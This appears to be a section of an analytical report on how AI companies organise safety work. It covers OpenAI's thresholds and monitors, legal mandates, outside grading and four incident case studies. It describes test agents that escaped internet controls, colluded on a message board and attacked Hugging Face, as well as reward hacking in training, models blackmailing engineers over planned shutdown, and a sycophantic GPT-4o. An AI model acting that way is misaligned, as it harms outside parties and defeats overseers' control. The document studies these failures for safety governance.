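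The threshold did affect work before release. OpenAI isolated risky workloads from the internet and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Safety staff can therefore help stop work during training, without waiting for a launch. OpenAI also began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, including by changing reward models to discourage unsafe behavior. Those changes are design-stage work, whereas isolation and monitoring mostly contain a model that may already be dangerous.

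OpenAI attributed these changes to the Hugging Face attack as well as to Astra, so the threshold doesn't fully explain them. Astra took no part in the attack. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called it the first model the company had designated Critical, so the models that broke out did not have that designation. This failure, the most serious known, happened in a category that OpenAI tracked, but below the level at which its framework required the strictest safeguards during development.

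By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organized the company's safeguards by stage, from sealed-off environments during research to incident response. OpenAI had promised in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to combine safeguards for training and deployment. If the revision gives a named team the power to pause training, it will change the mandate more than the summer's new reporting lines did.

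### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks have legal duties, and they can sign a code of practice to show that they are meeting them. The code requires them to give regulators a safety framework. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, published a template based on the code's safety and security chapter. The template's section on responsibility covers defining who is responsible, allocating appropriate resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. Allocating resources addresses a problem that moving a team does not solve. The hospital specialists, for example, had access to the board but no protected time.

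California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use internally. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The fines make a written mandate more binding, but they also give companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer language. New York's law is the RAISE Act. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules, so some of the legal requirements began as the companies' own views of which risks matter.

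OpenAI's response to the Californian and European rules mostly assigns legal responsibility to particular parts of the company. One subsidiary is responsible for compliance in California. Another, OpenAI Ireland, is responsible for compliance in Europe, and its board oversees the risks there. The *Frontier Governance Framework* allows several people to propose changes, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are required, so lawyers have considerable influence over one of the company's two lists of severe risks. Leveson would worry that they might concentrate on records, but they are also the most likely to notice that a new law covers a risk the safety teams had stopped tracking.

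The law focuses on catastrophe, but a company can always assign its safety teams other risks as well. The legal definition is broader than OpenAI's own in one respect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or injuries. A cyberattack that killed 100 people would therefore count only under the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The 200 separate deaths in the earlier example would probably count under neither.

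The bigger effect may be on priorities. A manager with too few staff will probably deal with a risk that has a legal deadline and a possible fine before one that has neither. Provan and Rae warned of a similar effect in industrial companies. Anthropic tries to limit this effect by putting its legal obligations in separate documents. This lets its policy concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, but it doesn't give staff more time to do the work.

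### How outside graders score the frameworks

The most detailed grading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI. It scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median score for governance, which covers decision-making, challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency, was 20%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between the median and this combined best score was larger for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. The researchers suggest that companies can copy governance arrangements from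 other industries, while some methods for analyzing AI risks do not yet exist.

Most companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and only three others mentioned a similar role. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which Schuett recommends. Most also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on risk categories chosen in advance. A safety team that did only what its framework required would therefore have little reason to look for new hazards like sycophancy.

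The scores measure what companies have written down. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that practice may differ from the documents, that they checked for commitments without assessing their quality, and that scoring involves judgment. They based their criteria on an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the paper, and colleagues, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. Some scores are also out of date because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and Google revised its framework in April. A company could raise its governance score by publishing the name and powers of a committee it already has, which would help outsiders but would not change who attends the meeting where engineers choose the training data.

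## What the research and incidents of AI companies show

A written mandate lists the risks a company has promised to watch. The company's public failures and its researchers' papers are better evidence of which risks staff worked on and which they missed. This evidence is much more limited than the evidence from hospitals, where researchers could sample investigations at random. AI companies choose which papers to publish and only occasionally explain an incident in detail.

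### What company researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and had a model sort these into eight categories by title and abstract. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

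Company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing. Companies published little on policy or on how deployed models affect people. Strauss and colleagues classify both alignment and testing as pre-release work, but alignment research can change how a model is trained, while most testing begins only after training.

The researchers also searched the whole collection, including papers unrelated to safety, for words linked to risks that arise when AI is used. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. Only six company papers covered sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features or reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended). None studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

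The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, not just of safety research. Companies devoted 16% of that work to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities.

Papers on accuracy, which includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, made up 1.6% of the companies' output and 0.8% of the universities'. Papers on misinformation made up 0.5% of the companies' output and 1.5% of the universities', and the pattern was similar for medicine. Inventing facts makes a chatbot a worse product, so the people who build it have their own reason to fix the problem. They may have less reason to stop it from writing convincing propaganda, because that could please the customer who asked for it.

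This is roughly what Hopkins would predict for safety staff who report to a product department. But Strauss and colleagues did not record which team wrote each paper, and their keywords were crude. The medical keywords included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could easily have missed a study of depressed teenagers who confide in a chatbot.

An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only technical work on developing safe models, so its results can't show whether the companies neglected harms from models in use. Of these papers, 31 were about using human feedback better in training, 19 about interpretability (working out what a model's internal numbers represent), ten about robustness to unusual inputs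 and nine about safety evaluations. Strauss and colleagues reused part of this collection, so the two studies are not fully independent.

By a rough count, 45 of the 80 papers deal with ways to build or train a model differently, which would be strong measures at the design stage if developers used them. Hospital investigators proposed far weaker measures, but they have to ask particular colleagues to change something, while researchers can publish a promising technique without asking anyone to adopt it.

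Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact, and did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study it. Two years later, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found each other and attacked another company together. The attack was an example of the kind of risk missing from the papers they reviewed, though OpenAI may have studied it without publishing anything.

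### What a count of papers leaves out

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies keep safety research to themselves. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, so publishing it helps competitors. A paper on defending models may teach attackers how to get past the defense, while most interpretability papers carry less risk of this kind. Research also sometimes goes unpublished because the researchers don't want to write the paper.

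Legal risk probably also discourages companies from publishing research on harms in use. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's records of live conversations can reveal bias, manipulation or breaches of privacy for which it might be liable. Companies may therefore do more of this research than their papers show. The study also left out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, which describe much of their safety testing.

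Placement also biases counts of published papers, because managers in a research department usually expect their staff to publish, whereas people who ban propaganda accounts or write usage rules have little reason to. Such counts therefore mostly measure the output of safety units in research. If Google's responsibility team published less after its move to global affairs, it might still be running as many tests as before.

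Even good research may not influence a release. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it had staff studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but it later acknowledged that their work was not yet part of its release process. Anthropic researchers had already published evidence that human feedback can teach a model to flatter.

### Sycophancy and the testers' unease

The testers who felt that something was off about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o were experienced model designers who spent time talking to each new model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". They were about as close to the design work as testers can be. This closeness helped them notice a possible problem, as Perrow and Leveson would expect, but it did not give them the power to act on it. No one had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing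 the risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch despite the experts' doubts, without naming a person or team. A safety manager may have objected, agreed or not taken part, and each possibility would suggest a different problem with the company's structure.

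OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but staff had no release test to check whether the model followed it. Whether a written mandate covered this risk therefore depends on the document consulted.

OpenAI had also tested many of the update's changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. The damage seems to have come from combining them, the kind of hazard Leveson warned about. Embedding a safety reviewer with each group of engineers would not have helped much unless someone also examined the combined model.

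Afterward OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that experts' bad impressions of a model would now be grounds for blocking its launch, even if trial users liked it. That promise was easy to make in the days after OpenAI withdrew the update, but it will be harder to keep when experts dislike a model that users love.

### Who was responsible for the safety of the tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything. The models worked as agents that could run programs and carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged information on an improvised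 message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. But staff had already seen several warnings, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

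- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent use the message board and noticed forbidden access to the internet.
- **June 27:** a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- **July 5:** security staff opened an incident after the agents had overloaded an internal service. They removed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.
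- **July 19:** another alarm led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents with the Hugging Face attack the next day.

The staff who responded on July 5 fixed a security problem. The leaders in charge of that response did not know that agents were using a message board or understand why the agents' cooperation mattered. Others at OpenAI had seen the board in May and June, but the information had not reached the people who could have kept the tests from resuming.

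OpenAI's blog post on the incident names no team responsible for keeping the evaluations themselves safe. Preparedness assessed what models could do, security staff protected the company's systems, and alignment researchers studied whether models behaved as intended. A test in which models might attack outsiders involves all three subjects, so each group could reasonably have thought that another was responsible.

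The technical report gives some support to this explanation. It says agents' behavior may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". OpenAI promised to specify which teams must respond, who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear in June.

Control over public releases would not have solved the problem, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The *Preparedness Framework* tracked cyber capability, but a mandate to measure a dangerous ability does not by itself give a safety team control over the test.

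OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, which it considered the riskiest uses, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert also might not have led staff to stop the evaluation, since the alarm on June 27 had not.

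The hazard began in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use did not work. Some earned rewards for it, which can reinforce the behavior. OpenAI found the trend when it reviewed the records after the attack. A team that had noticed the trend during training could have changed the rewards or removed tasks that agents had no legitimate way to complete.

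### How much the reorganization explains

The dates don't support blaming the attack on OpenAI's decision to put its safety teams under research. OpenAI missed the May and June warnings while Preparedness still had its own head and safety systems had a leader outside research. Agents were already on the internet when WIRED reported the merger on July 10.

The attack also doesn't show that the older structure was to blame. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. Similar problems at companies with different structures suggest that more capable agents were part of the cause, though too little is known about the other incidents to compare how staff responded.

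The outside investigation also provides little evidence on this question. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period was a sensible choice for studying how the agents behaved, but it excluded the warnings in May and June, which would show more about how OpenAI's teams worked together. The company says it is still reviewing that earlier period itself.

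OpenAI (2026) placed its own review under the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, also reviewed the investigation and remedies. Committee members do not answer to the managers who ran the tests, which gives them some independence. But both groups already oversaw parts of OpenAI's safety system, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

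The remedies look stronger than those in the hospital studies. Under the action hierarchy, cutting research systems off from the internet and changing what training rewards are strong measures. Monitors that alert staff are medium measures, and a new plan for escalating concerns is a weak one. OpenAI was also working on a way to stop a test automatically if staff do not respond to an alert, which would make monitoring depend less on people.

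Unlike many hospital panels, OpenAI's investigators could ask their own employer for such changes, and a widely reported disaster gave managers a strong reason to approve expensive ones. However, some of these changes were still only planned in August, and the company had been developing many of the alignment methods before the attack.

### Slowing Astra after the reorganization

OpenAI decided quickly to slow work on Astra. Based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it concluded on August 6, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it announced the slowdown the next day. The safety teams had already moved under research, but at least in this case, a worrying test result still reached people with the power to act on it.

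Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing the release of one of its own models over cyber concerns. A written threshold makes it easier for a tester to raise an objection, because the tester only has to show that a model may have reached it, not persuade a research manager that such models are dangerous in general.

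The threshold also predated the reorganization, so the August decision may show that a good mandate can remain effective under a new boss. A problem without a threshold, such as users' emotional dependence on a model, would better test the new structure.

OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. As soon as it discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some experiments in which models could run code or reach the internet. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Part of the slowdown had therefore begun before staff reached their conclusion about Astra.

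Political pressure is another possible explanation. TechSpot raises the question of how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders influenced OpenAI, but the post it shows is from August 10, three days after the announcement. The threat could have influenced the longer statement on August 18, but probably not the original decision. The US government was also working out how to evaluate models before their release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

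The slowdown's effect on OpenAI's schedule is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, 27 days after the August 7 notice, but the original release date was unclear, so the length of the delay is unknown. The work may have delayed later models more, since OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI released Astra with a Critical rating and planned to let only a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first. It kept the capability and dealt with the danger mainly through security, monitoring and limits on access. It still acted much earlier than it did on sycophancy, which it addressed after the sycophantic model had reached the public.

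### Changing how Claude learns

Anthropic provides a clearer example of safety staff changing a model's training. In 2025 it published tests that placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, such as learning that engineers planned to shut them down. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic's staff tried to find and remove the cause of this behavior in the company's own model, Claude.

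Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic checked for misaligned behavior during training, and this problem was among those it found. The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not taught the model how to behave when it could use tools and act on its own.

The researchers first trained an experimental model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Across three tests, this reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

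In another approach, the researchers wrote conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

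The broader audit matters because a team can improve a test score without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail tests, and its blackmail rate on those tests was close to zero. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which benefited from the newer methods. A safety team whose only mandate was to lower the blackmail rate could have declared success with Sonnet 4.5.

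Changing the training data is a strong measure at the design stage, and Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. But its staff had found the problem while training Claude 4, and the fuller remedy reached users only in later models. OpenAI's removal of goblins from its training data also came too late for GPT-5.5. A lab that finds a hazard during training may still not have time to understand it before launch.

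Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that their tests covered only some of the ways a model might misbehave. They do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, which was a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. Success against blackmail is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would have avoided OpenAI's problem.

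It is also unclear who these researchers report to, though they evidently had access to production training. Access and reporting line are the two halves of placement. One co-author, Jan Leike, left OpenAI in 2024 complaining about its priorities. Comparing his work at the two companies would not isolate the effect of placement, because the companies differ in many other ways and the work took place in different years.

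### The four cases side by side

For each case, the table shows when staff noticed a problem, when the company took effective action, and whether a written mandate covered the risk.

| Case | First known warning | First effective action | Risk in a written mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Release gate: testers' unease, after earlier discussions of the risk | Response stage: prompt change and rollback | Partly: in the Model Spec, but without a release test |
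| Attack on Hugging Face | Design stage: agents' behavior in training | Response to harm, though before any release | Partly: cyber capability was a tracked category, but responsibility for safe testing was unclear |
| Astra's cyber capability | Tests before release | Before release: paused work, stronger security and limited access | Yes: OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |
| Misconduct by Claude in fictional dilemmas | Design stage: check during training | Design stage of later models | Unclear for 2025; Anthropic's 2026 policy covers sabotage by misaligned models |

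Another coder might disagree with some of these entries. The Hugging Face case doesn't fit the three stages well, because investigators were responding to real harm from a model that OpenAI had never released. One could also count the whole attack as covered, because the framework already required security controls during development.

The only clear "yes" in the last column is for a case where OpenAI acted before any known harm. This fits the idea that specific thresholds help staff act early, but it is a single case with other possible explanations. Anthropic's researchers changed training though no obvious threshold required it, which suggests that access to the design work can be enough for some problems.

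The cases are more useful for disproving sweeping claims than for measuring how often something happens. None shows whether a different reporting line would have produced a better result.

Publicity also distorts the sample. Suppose a company's safety staff fix 80 of 100 hazards during training and miss the other 20. If all 20 failures become public but the company writes about only four of its successes, outsiders will think staff caught 17% of the hazards (4 of 24) instead of 80%. A company that hid its failures and advertised its successes would make its staff look more effective than they are.

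Three of the four cases come from OpenAI, partly because it explained them in unusual detail. Counting them against the company would punish it for disclosure. Anthropic chose to publish a success, and nobody outside the company knows how many attempts to change Claude's training failed or were not approved.

The Decoder reports that METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Such a log would be more useful for judging safety teams if it also included hazards that staff fixed before any harm occurred. Each entry could give the date of the first warning, the team that received it, and the date someone changed the model or stopped the test.
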